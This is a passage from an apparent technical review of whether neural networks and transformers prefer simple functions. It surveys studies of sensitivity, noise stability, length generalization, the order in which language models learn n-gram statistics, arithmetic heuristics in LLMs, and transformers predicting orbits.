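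The proof works in both directions:

- From network to program: every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. To describe the network, one lists where they are. With $N$ of them, each position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the whole list takes about $N \log_2 N$.
- From program to network: a fixed set of weights imitates a general-purpose computer, and the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in one large matrix stores the program. A program of a million bits needs roughly $1{,}000{,}000/20 = 50{,}000$ nonzero weights.

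Since $K/\log_2 K$ grows with $K$, the best solution to a training objective with the right amount of weight decay compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code. This link is more direct than the one Shaw and colleagues found, because they had to design a special code for the weights, whereas weight decay is already widely used.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, though. It does not cover ordinary transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, although writing out intermediate steps is one way around this limit. Without a smallest nonzero value, the norm would no longer count weights. The result is also asymptotic, so it does not determine which of two programs is favored if one is only a few bits shorter. Most importantly, it describes the best possible solution, which gradient descent may miss, as it did in the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues.

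Musat also asked whether random weights would favour short programs in these looped networks, as the volume hypothesis might suggest, and the answer so far is partly negative. When the weights are drawn independently and the network grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare if the expected number of nonzero weights also grows. If that number stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether distributions of the first kind could favour short programs in some other way. For now, the theorem gives a reason to expect simplicity from minimizing the norm, but no reason to expect it from random sampling.

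### What changes for language models

The experiments that guess or count solutions all examine networks that fit every training example. A language model usually sees most of its pre-training data about once and never fits all of it, so there are no exact fits whose volumes could be compared, and the hypothesis has to be restated in terms of loss. The strongest version in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* is that training behaves exactly like the Bayesian learning of singular learning theory, with the distribution of the starting weights as the prior. The paper describes this version as probably false for real networks and a weaker one as more plausible. In the weaker version, the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume, regardless of what happens inside it.

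The same paper estimates such a volume for Pythia 31M, a small language model. It finds that random starting weights would have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of giving nearly the same predictions as the trained model (within 0.01 nats on average). That is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to store each one at ordinary precision, so the estimate is at best a loose measure of the model's complexity. It also cannot settle the dispute, because that would require comparing the volumes of several regions with how often training ends in each.

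The order of learning probably matters more for a model that sees its data only once than for a network that trains until it fits everything. If gradient descent learns a pattern slowly, or the pattern is rare in the text, the model may not learn it before the data run out, however much volume its solution occupies. The choice of optimizer could then affect what a model learns, as Dragutinović and colleagues suspect of Muon. If volume decided the outcome, switching between reasonable optimizers should make little difference, which is closer to what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found when they compared losses across datasets.

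Gradient descent's lead shrank as Pakman and colleagues added images, so the question might become unimportant with enough data. Applying that trend to language models requires an enormous extrapolation, because even with the largest training set there were at least 127 weights per image, while language models often train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

During fine-tuning, a model may go through a small dataset several times and fit it exactly, as in the image experiments, but it starts from pre-trained weights and usually moves only a short way from them. The solution it reaches then depends more on which solutions lie near those weights than on how much of the whole parameter space each one fills.

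## Whether transformers prefer simple functions in controlled tests

Program length is a poor guide to what transformers learn easily. The transformers that Mészáros and colleagues trained failed at even numbers, a task on which LSTMs mostly succeeded. Many researchers instead use average sensitivity, which they can compute for a small function without training a network.

Take a function $f$ that gives a yes/no answer for every string $x$ of $n$ bits. Its sensitivity at $x$ is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. The average over all strings is

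$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Every flip changes the parity of a string, so parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, the highest possible. "Copy the first bit" changes only when the first bit flips, so its average sensitivity is 1 for strings of any length. If coin tosses decide the answers, each flip changes the answer half the time, which gives about $n/2$.

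### Transformers compared with LSTMs

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) first looked at untrained networks. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity far more often than LSTMs. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

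They then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until the networks fitted every label. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended lower in the transformers. Random labels contain no pattern, so the difference must come from the networks and how they train.

Transformers and LSTMs differed most clearly on two versions of parity on 40 bits, with 30,000 training strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily, while transformers struggled even to fit the training data. When the label was the parity of just four of the bits, which has a sensitivity of 4, transformers generalized well, while LSTMs fitted the training strings perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Transformers learned the four-bit rule even with 5–20% of the training labels flipped, and they trained for a long time without fitting the flipped labels.

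Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that a preference for low sensitivity does not directly explain this success. There are 91,390 ways to choose four bits out of 40, and all the resulting parities have the same sensitivity, so the preference does not favor the right one over the others. The LSTM's failure also has a more specific explanation, which is that it reads from left to right. It can compute full parity by remembering a single bit, but for the four-bit version it must also track its position.

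### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

Transformers can represent parity with suitable weights, so their difficulty with it must lie in finding those weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this difficulty to how a transformer combines its inputs. An attention layer takes weighted averages over positions. If the attention weights are spread over $n$ positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about $1/n$, yet for parity this change has to reverse the answer. Layer normalization divides a signal by its standard deviation, so it can amplify the change when the standard deviation is close to zero. However, this also amplifies the effect of small changes in the network's weights.

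Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, here the average squared change in a network's output when its weights move by a tiny random amount. For outputs of +1 and −1 and a network much wider than it is deep, they prove that in the limit of long inputs

$$\text{sharpness} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{n} - (\text{a term that shrinks exponentially with width})$$

For parity the fraction is 1, so on long enough inputs, even a tiny change to the weights makes the network no more accurate than one that outputs 0 for every string. For "copy the first bit" the fraction is $1/n$, which approaches 0 as the inputs get longer, and the theorem predicts no such difficulty.

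In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower for three less sensitive functions and hardly grew. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function. On the remaining strings, the transformers' answers were less sensitive than the random function. When new transformers learned those answers in full, they settled in flatter regions than transformers that learned the random function. This is evidence that flatness links sensitivity to what training finds, although the theorem describes the loss landscape and does not prove where gradient descent will end up.

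Writing out intermediate steps removes the problem. If a model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the next bit and the previous result. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion with a PAC-Bayes bound. They write a function as a sum of parities over subsets of the bits and call the size of the largest subset its degree. The main sharpness term in their bound grows with the cube of the degree, so it is 1,000 times as large for the parity of 40 bits as for the parity of four. With intermediate steps, the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the string. The bound assumes that the learned solution is at least as flat as one they built by hand and that its weights are no larger. The networks they trained met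 this condition easily.

An average can hide a good deal, however. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings at which no single flip changes the answer. They prove that for all sufficiently long inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings, where $N$ is the input length, $D$ the width and $L$ the number of layers. Parity has none, so its solutions take up zero volume in the parameter space. "Copy the first bit" has none either, which means that almost every transformer must eventually fail at one of the simplest functions there is. In their experiments, transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths.

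The failure may also be very rare. With a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives about $N^{59}$ strings. At a length of 1,000, that would be $10^{177}$ strings out of $10^{301}$, so a network could satisfy the theorem and still be correct on almost all of them. The result is a strong form of the volume argument, but it implies little about average accuracy.

### Noise stability as a better measure

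Vasudeva and colleagues extended average sensitivity beyond bit strings in 2024 and used it to track grokking. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida argue in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) that the measure still suits language models poorly, because it comes from the theory of yes/no inputs and changes only one input at a time. They measured how strongly each token in 256-token texts influenced the outputs of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only five to ten tokens had a large influence, usually including the first and last. A classical theorem that uses average sensitivity to bound the number of influential inputs allowed up to 1,024, more than the number of tokens in each text. This is evidence against the usefulness of the bound more than against the measure, because the influences they plotted are themselves a form of sensitivity.

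Their alternative, noise stability, disturbs all inputs at once. For bit strings, let $y$ be a copy of $x$ in which each bit has flipped with probability $(1-\rho)/2$, and let the function's outputs be +1 and −1. Then

$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x)f(y)]=\sum_S \rho^{|S|}\,\hat f_S^{\,2}$$

where $\hat f_S$ is the weight of the parity over subset $S$ when $f$ is written as a sum of parities. A value of 1 means that the noise never changes the answer. The parity of $k$ bits has a stability of $\rho^k$, so rules that combine many bits lose stability quickly. The table applies the measures to functions of 40 bits, with $\rho=0.9$, so that each bit flips with a probability of 5%.

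| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings where no single flip matters | Noise stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | none | 0.90 |
| Parity of four chosen bits | 4 | none | 0.66 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | 5.0 | 76% | 0.73 |
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | none | 0.015 |

Majority is more sensitive on average than the four-bit parity, but it is more robust to noise because its sensitivity is concentrated in strings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The claim that transformers prefer simple functions therefore leads to different predictions depending on whether simplicity is measured by average sensitivity or by robustness to noise.

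The same definition works for real-valued inputs, with random noise added to each number. Haris and colleagues used both measures to calculate upper bounds on how much of a language model's function consists of terms that combine 15 or more tokens. The bounds from noise stability were two to ten times as tight.

Haris and colleagues also rewarded the model during training for giving similar outputs on a text and on a copy with random tokens changed. This shortened training on addition with remainders from about 4,500 steps to 3,300. In a small test on Wikipedia text, the model reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps, although each step needed an extra pass through the network. They had not expected the speed-up. A closer match between the bias toward stability and the task doesn't obviously explain it, because addition with remainders is a sensitive task in which changing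 either number changes the answer.

### When noise makes the simple answer win

*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers can learn a rule from inputs that contain errors. The researchers labelled random bit strings correctly, then flipped each input bit with probability $p$. They trained the networks on these noisy strings and tested them on clean ones.

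A small example shows why this is difficult. Let the answer be yes only if three bits are all 1, and let $p$ be 25%. When a learner sees 111, the original string was also 111 with a probability of only $0.75^3$, or 42%. The best guess is therefore "no" for every noisy string, although that is wrong for a clean 111. The noise has made the best rule for the training data simpler than the true rule. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues prove that the best rule $f^*$ has an average sensitivity of about

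$$\frac{n}{\pi}\,\arccos\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q=2p(1-p)$ is the chance that exactly one of two independently noisy copies of a bit has flipped. This comes to $0.43n$ at 10% noise and $0.24n$ at 30%, compared with $0.5n$ for the true function.

Parity, and majority over an odd number of bits, are exceptions because the true rule is also the best rule for noisy strings, and the transformers did well on them. On majorities of three or five bits hidden in longer strings, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But when the researchers drew 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits, the transformers typically failed to find the true function. Their predictions on new noisy strings were nearly optimal, so they had learned something close to the best rule for noisy strings instead.

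Any learner that minimizes its error on noisy data should prefer $f^*$, so that failure alone is not evidence of simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a "trap", a case in which the true function and $f^*$ were almost equally accurate on noisy strings but $f^*$ was much less sensitive. Transformers moved towards $f^*$. LSTMs also missed the true function, but by memorizing the training set. When the researchers changed the loss to reward sensitivity, transformers could find the true function, but only if the reward had just the right strength. The reward did not help where $f^*$ was clearly more accurate.

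This is good causal evidence that the bias can determine which of two nearly equal solutions a model learns, though only for independent bit flips and fairly high noise. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in ordinary text may likewise keep language models from learning exact skills such as arithmetic. Models that write out their steps may be less affected, because each step is less sensitive to changes in its input than the whole calculation is.

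*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain fully connected networks of earlier sections. The networks were trained to predict the parity of half the bits in a string, and in some experiments a fraction of the labels were flipped. Flipped labels harmed the transformers less than the MLPs, but longer strings harmed the transformers more.

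More data could also make the transformers worse. The table gives their accuracy on 18-bit strings without noise, after training for either 10,000 steps or a number of steps that grew with the dataset.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: new strings | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: new strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
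| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformers could not fit even the training data. With ten times as many steps, they learned the rule perfectly, so the earlier failure was due to too little training. The transformers in the trap experiment, by contrast, fitted their data well but learned the wrong rule. MLPs generally improved with more data when the number of training steps was fixed.

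Paren also gave the networks five weak features, each right 60% of the time, and one complex parity feature that was always right. Compared with training on a fixed set of 8,000 examples, training on fresh examples in every batch made the MLPs better at using the parity feature, but the transformers often did worse. This resembles the shortcuts Shah and colleagues found in image networks, except that the transformers here often learned little.

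Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers, but the comparison can't isolate that bias. At the same width setting, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. They also trained with weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorization, while the MLPs had neither. Some of the transformers' tolerance of wrong labels may come from these settings.

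### Short programs and longer inputs

A model that has learned to sort ten numbers may not be able to sort twenty, since many rules agree up to length ten and differ beyond it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) links length generalization to simplicity. It conjectures that a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP is a small programming language whose operations imitate what a transformer's layers can do, and RASP-L is a restricted version meant to contain only what transformers learn easily.

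The conjecture fits a range of results. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers could extend counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a sequence without repeated symbols to longer inputs. They had trouble with addition, parity, and copying sequences with repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program. The 2023 paper also used the conjecture to get transformers trained from scratch to extend parity and addition to much longer inputs. It describes a case where the conjecture predicts correctly and a rival account based on low degree does not.

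However, the prediction depends on the choice of language. Hahn and Rofin prove that parity has a simple program in the original RASP that works at every length, so the conjecture is right about parity only with the restrictions in RASP-L. Measuring simplicity in a language designed around transformers is reasonable, but much of the explanation then comes from the restrictions. We still need to explain what makes an operation easy for a transformer to learn.

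*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not be enough. A small transformer might find one by chance, but a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, at least until training finds one worth strengthening. The later theorems imply that the conjecture can only hold up to some length, because almost every transformer eventually makes mistakes on "copy the first bit" as inputs get longer, and that task must have about the shortest program of all. For parity, Hahn and Rofin show that the slightest deviation from an exact solution causes failure on long enough inputs, even if the exact solution works at all lengths.

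Which programs are short depends on the architecture. A looped transformer, the kind in Musat's theorem, can compute parity by repeating one simple step as many times as the input requires. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports that looped transformers generalized to longer inputs on parity, copying and addition better than the standard methods it tested.

### Choosing a hypothesis from the prompt

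Simplicity can also matter after training, when a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) studies this with Markov chains and linear regression. In a Markov chain of order $k$, the last $k$ symbols determine the probabilities for the next one. With two possible symbols, a chain of order 1 has two adjustable probabilities and a chain of order 3 has eight. The order-3 chain can always fit the data at least as well as the order-1 chain, because its probabilities can be set to depend only on the last symbol.

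Bayesian inference still favors the simpler hypothesis when it is sufficient, because the complex one spreads its probability over many more sequences. As a rough rule, each adjustable number adds a penalty of $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits after $n$ symbols. For 200 symbols, the six extra probabilities add about 23 bits. If the source really has order 1, fitting accidental patterns in the sequence recovers only about 4 of those bits on average, so Bayesian inference strongly favors order 1.

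After training on tasks of differing complexity, the transformers consistently picked the simplest hypothesis that was sufficient for the prompt, rather than defaulting to the most flexible one. The paper suggests that this may be an inherent bias of transformers trained on diverse tasks. But such training itself rewards the behaviour, since a model has a lower loss when it matches its predictions to the source of each prompt, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributes.

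Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam’s Razor*, explain why next-token training would reward it. They apply to the prompt the accounting that Finzi and colleagues applied to a whole training run. The total loss over a sequence then covers both the rule the model infers and the errors that remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;\approx\; \text{bits for the inferred rule} + \text{bits for the data, given the rule}$$

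Suppose two models see the same sequence of yes/no answers and both eventually predict it perfectly, but one guesses for the first five answers and the other for the first fifty. Their total losses are about 5 and 50 bits, so training to lower the total favours the model that infers the rule sooner.

"Simple" here means that the model can infer the rule quickly, though the rule may not have a short program. The result also describes what the training objective rewards, and a real transformer may fall short of that. Elmoznino and colleagues use the theory to identify shortcomings in current methods of in-context learning.

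### From bit strings to text

Researchers can list every possible function on bit strings and calculate its sensitivity exactly, but they can't do this for text. Swapping a random word in a sentence usually produces nonsense, so the change in a language model's output partly reflects how it handles unfamiliar input. The differences between architectures also don't always carry over to text. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that both transformers and LSTMs learned increasingly sensitive functions when trained to judge the sentiment of texts, but the transformers' final functions were not consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs'. Even on bit strings, the transformers' advantage on sparse rules disappeared when the strings varied in length.

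The toy tasks may also call for different biases than text does. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by redesigning the transformer for each dataset, much as they had earlier done with activation functions in small networks. They replaced the activation function and the softmax, which computes attention weights, with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves to one dataset, froze them, and trained new models from scratch on the same dataset or on another.

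The gains were large on algorithmic tasks. Models learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and results varied much less between random starting points. For copying, the researchers trained models on sequences of up to 10 symbols and tested them on 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely at the unseen lengths. A version that encoded positions differently did somewhat better, and fitting the curves improved it further. But few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the redesigned transformers did worse than the standard one.

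The results were different on text. On simple children's stories, the redesigned transformers predicted the next token correctly about half a percentage point more often in most of the sizes tested. The gains were also small on Shakespeare and Wikipedia, and somewhat larger on computer code. A transformer redesigned for one of these datasets did about equally well on the others.

The standard transformer's biases thus suit text much better than they suit parity, addition or copying. Its failures on such tasks are weak evidence that it will fail on text. Its preference for low-sensitivity functions on bit strings also does not prove that the same preference explains its success on text. Teney and colleagues used models far smaller than current language models, so their experiments don't show whether even the small gains on text would persist with more data.

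## Whether language models learn compact rules from text

The biases that transformers show on bit strings may be weak evidence of how they learn from text, so the simplicity account also needs tests on models trained on language. Researchers have studied the order in which these models learn patterns and the mechanisms they develop. They have also found simple regularities that the models miss.

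### Word frequencies first, longer patterns later

The simplest statistic a language model can learn is how often each token occurs. How often one token follows another is slightly more informative. These statistics are called unigram and bigram frequencies, because an n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested when Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters learn n-gram statistics, the frequencies of short token sequences. They counted n-grams in Pythia's training text and generated artificial text from the counts. Their bigram text, for example, contains each pair of adjacent tokens as often as real text does but is otherwise random. They measured the loss of saved checkpoints on the artificial text. A model that had learned only pair frequencies would predict bigram text about as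 well as possible, while a model whose predictions also rely on grammar and a consistent topic does worse, because the text has neither.

The loss on unigram text reached its low point before the loss on bigram text. Both low points came between steps 64 and 256, in the first 0.2% of training, and the losses then rose until about step 1,000. The models had evidently relied on these statistics at first and then moved beyond them. Later the losses fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, with the models now able to work out from the start of a sequence what kind of text it was.

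Other architectures learn in the same order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints gave to words in new sentences with n-gram probabilities for $n$ from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked later in training for larger $n$, including in Mamba and in RWKV, a modern recurrent network. When transformers, Mamba and RWKV were trained on the same text in the same order, their word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. Architecture seems to matter much less on ordinary text than on parity, where transformers and LSTMs differ sharply.

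N-grams capture only neighbouring tokens. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, instead counted how many tokens act together. For example, "bank" makes "loan" more likely nearby, which is an interaction between two tokens. If "river" weakens that effect, three tokens interact. They made "clones" of WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) that preserve only interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. They generated the clones with simplified transformers that square the signals between layers. Squaring multiplies the contributions of different tokens, so $n$ layers capture interactions among up to $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, or 2, 3 and 5 tokens for one, two and three layers.

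They trained an ordinary transformer to fill in masked words in the real articles and tested it on the clones. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the clones. The loss on the low-order clones levelled off after about 60 passes, while the loss on the high-order clone kept falling.

A simplicity bias predicts that models learn simple patterns first, but gradient descent would also produce this order if it started with whatever lowers the loss most, a possibility that Belrose and colleagues raise themselves. Token frequencies help with every prediction, while a particular combination of five words helps with very few. The patterns also aren't learned in order from short descriptions to long ones. A table of five-token frequencies is enormous, and Lotfi and colleagues found that the compression bound for such a table was worse than random guessing. A model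 whose predictions resemble this table at some point in training need not contain one, but nobody has shown that the model has a short description at that point.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that they learned the most abstract, global statistics first and local dependencies later. Early on, the models applied patterns too broadly, and further training narrowed their use. Either order could be described as simplest first, since a broad rule without exceptions and a link between two neighbouring words are both simple, in different senses. Learning order is therefore evidence for a simplicity bias only if the measure of simplicity was fixed beforehand.

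The training data can produce an early shortcut too. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies how models learn to compare things, such as the areas of two countries. In its controlled experiments, models went through a phase of relying on how frequent the names were, because a few names were very common in the text and most were rare. If uneven data cause the shortcut, it is weak evidence about the network's own biases. The paper also follows OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters through pre-training. The smaller ones did not reliably learn to compare areas, so scale helps here.

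### Suppressing an early structure

The order in which a model learns things affects the final model only if what it learns early changes what it learns later. To test this, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained copies of BERT from scratch. BERT is a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words, and some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this specialization appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, scores jumped on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

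To find out whether the structure causes the ability, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{masked words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses grammatical attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

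| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Permanently suppressing the grammatical structure prevented the jump in grammatical ability, so the structure is more than a by-product. But the suppressed models still had their own sharp drop in loss, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues infer that the grammatical strategy competes with another one that depends less on word order and distance. Briefly suppressing the grammatical structure let the other strategy develop earlier and slightly improved the final loss. If the suppression lasted too long, the grammatical structure never emerged abruptly. The models turned out worst when the suppression ended just as the other strategy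 was forming.

The group interprets this as a harmful simplicity bias, with grammatical attention as the overly simple strategy that crowds out something useful. The evidence that the two strategies compete is good, because it comes from intervening in training, but the evidence that grammatical attention is the simpler one is much weaker. It rests on a fall in some complexity measures just before the structure appears, and on the idea that a structure humans can interpret must be simple. By speed of learning, the measure Marty and colleagues used, the rival strategy looks simpler, since it appeared at step 6,000 rather than 20,000. The benefit of brief suppression also stopped being significant in longer training runs, which supports the defenders' reply that enough training makes up for an unhelpful early preference.

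### Compact circuits and heuristics in arithmetic

Arithmetic has short, exact rules, and small networks can find them. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, and one can get the answer by turning the hand nine hours and then five more. The network did much the same. It represented each number as a handful of angles, added the angles, and gave each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

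$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number at which counting starts again and $k$ runs over a few frequencies. Every term equals 1 when $c$ is correct, and for wrong answers the terms partly cancel. When the researchers removed everything except these frequencies from the network's calculation, it still gave the right answers. Circuits like this are among the best evidence for the hypothesis that deep learning is a form of program synthesis.

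Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for an algorithm in models trained on general text: Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and the older GPT-J. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and proceeded in four steps:

1. They replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed.
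2. They kept the components with large effects and set all others to their average activity. In Llama3-8B, the remaining circuit retained 96% of the model's performance.
3. Within the circuit's later layers, they found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers.
4. For each of these neurons, they listed the number pairs that activated it most and checked whether at least 60% of them fitted a simple description.

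Llama3-8B does arithmetic with what Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics", and 91% of the neurons important for arithmetic fitted one of these heuristics. One neuron became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made answers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

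They then switched neurons off to test whether the heuristics produce the answers. Removing one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen by which heuristics applied to the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero. This was true at every checkpoint from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The model had therefore not switched from an algorithm to heuristics, or the reverse.

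Two features of the study limit the contrast with modular addition. The researchers chose the categories by looking at activation patterns, so an algorithm spread over many neurons could look like a collection of separate rules. These models also receive a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to add by carrying digits, as taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues note that another group found wave-like features similar to those in the small network in language models that do addition, and they consider these features one part of a larger mechanism.

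A defender of simplicity bias can reply that heuristics may be the shortest description for a mixed task. The small network had to learn only addition. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, in which sums are rare, and it must produce each answer in a fixed number of layers. Rules about size and evenness may add little to the description if the same neurons are useful elsewhere. The heuristics are also more compact than they look, because 3,200 neurons handle most of the roughly 500,000 additions of whole numbers with results up to 1,000. But each neuron has thousands of weights, so it isn't clear that the heuristics take fewer bits than a table of answers, let alone that they are the shortest solution, and nobody has measured this. As of 2024, larger models still relied on heuristics, since the 70-billion-parameter model used them too.

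### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Newton's law of gravity is a more striking example of a compact rule. The force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, and the planets' orbits follow from this law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned the law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of coordinate sequences from 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

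Good predictions do not show how a model makes them, so the group studied how the model extrapolated from small amounts of new data. They created 100 datasets in which the output depended only on the physical state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, and compared the copies' predictions. A model that had organized its knowledge by physical state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This model often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

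Next they fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself and used symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems led to five different laws, none of them Newton's. Two of the five were

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

A very simple method that was given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

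Missing information about a planet's mass explains at most some of the model's failure. A light planet and a slightly heavier one follow practically the same path, so the model could hardly infer the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again found a wrong law. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass made no difference, and the predictions were still poor.

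They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force given at ten of those positions, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the models had certainly read about Newton's law. Recognizing an unlabelled quantity is a different task from knowing the law, so this result is weak evidence of what the models had learned from text.

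The same group's work on the board game Othello suggests that such models may instead keep the information they need for the next move and neglect some of the rest. Their transformer, trained on lists of moves, proposed a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on arbitrary yes/no labels for board positions, it often treated different boards as the same, especially if they allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different ones. Much of the board was still recoverable, though. After fine-tuning to say which player had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

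This result fits the simplicity account quite well, since a summary that suffices for the training task is simpler than the full board. Defenders can make the same argument about orbits, because a model can continue an ellipse without calculating a force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the way the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the transformer as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained model and found that the best linear readout of position from its token representations had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map. Without accurate distances, a model cannot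 apply a law that depends on distance. In small experiments with sine waves, the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

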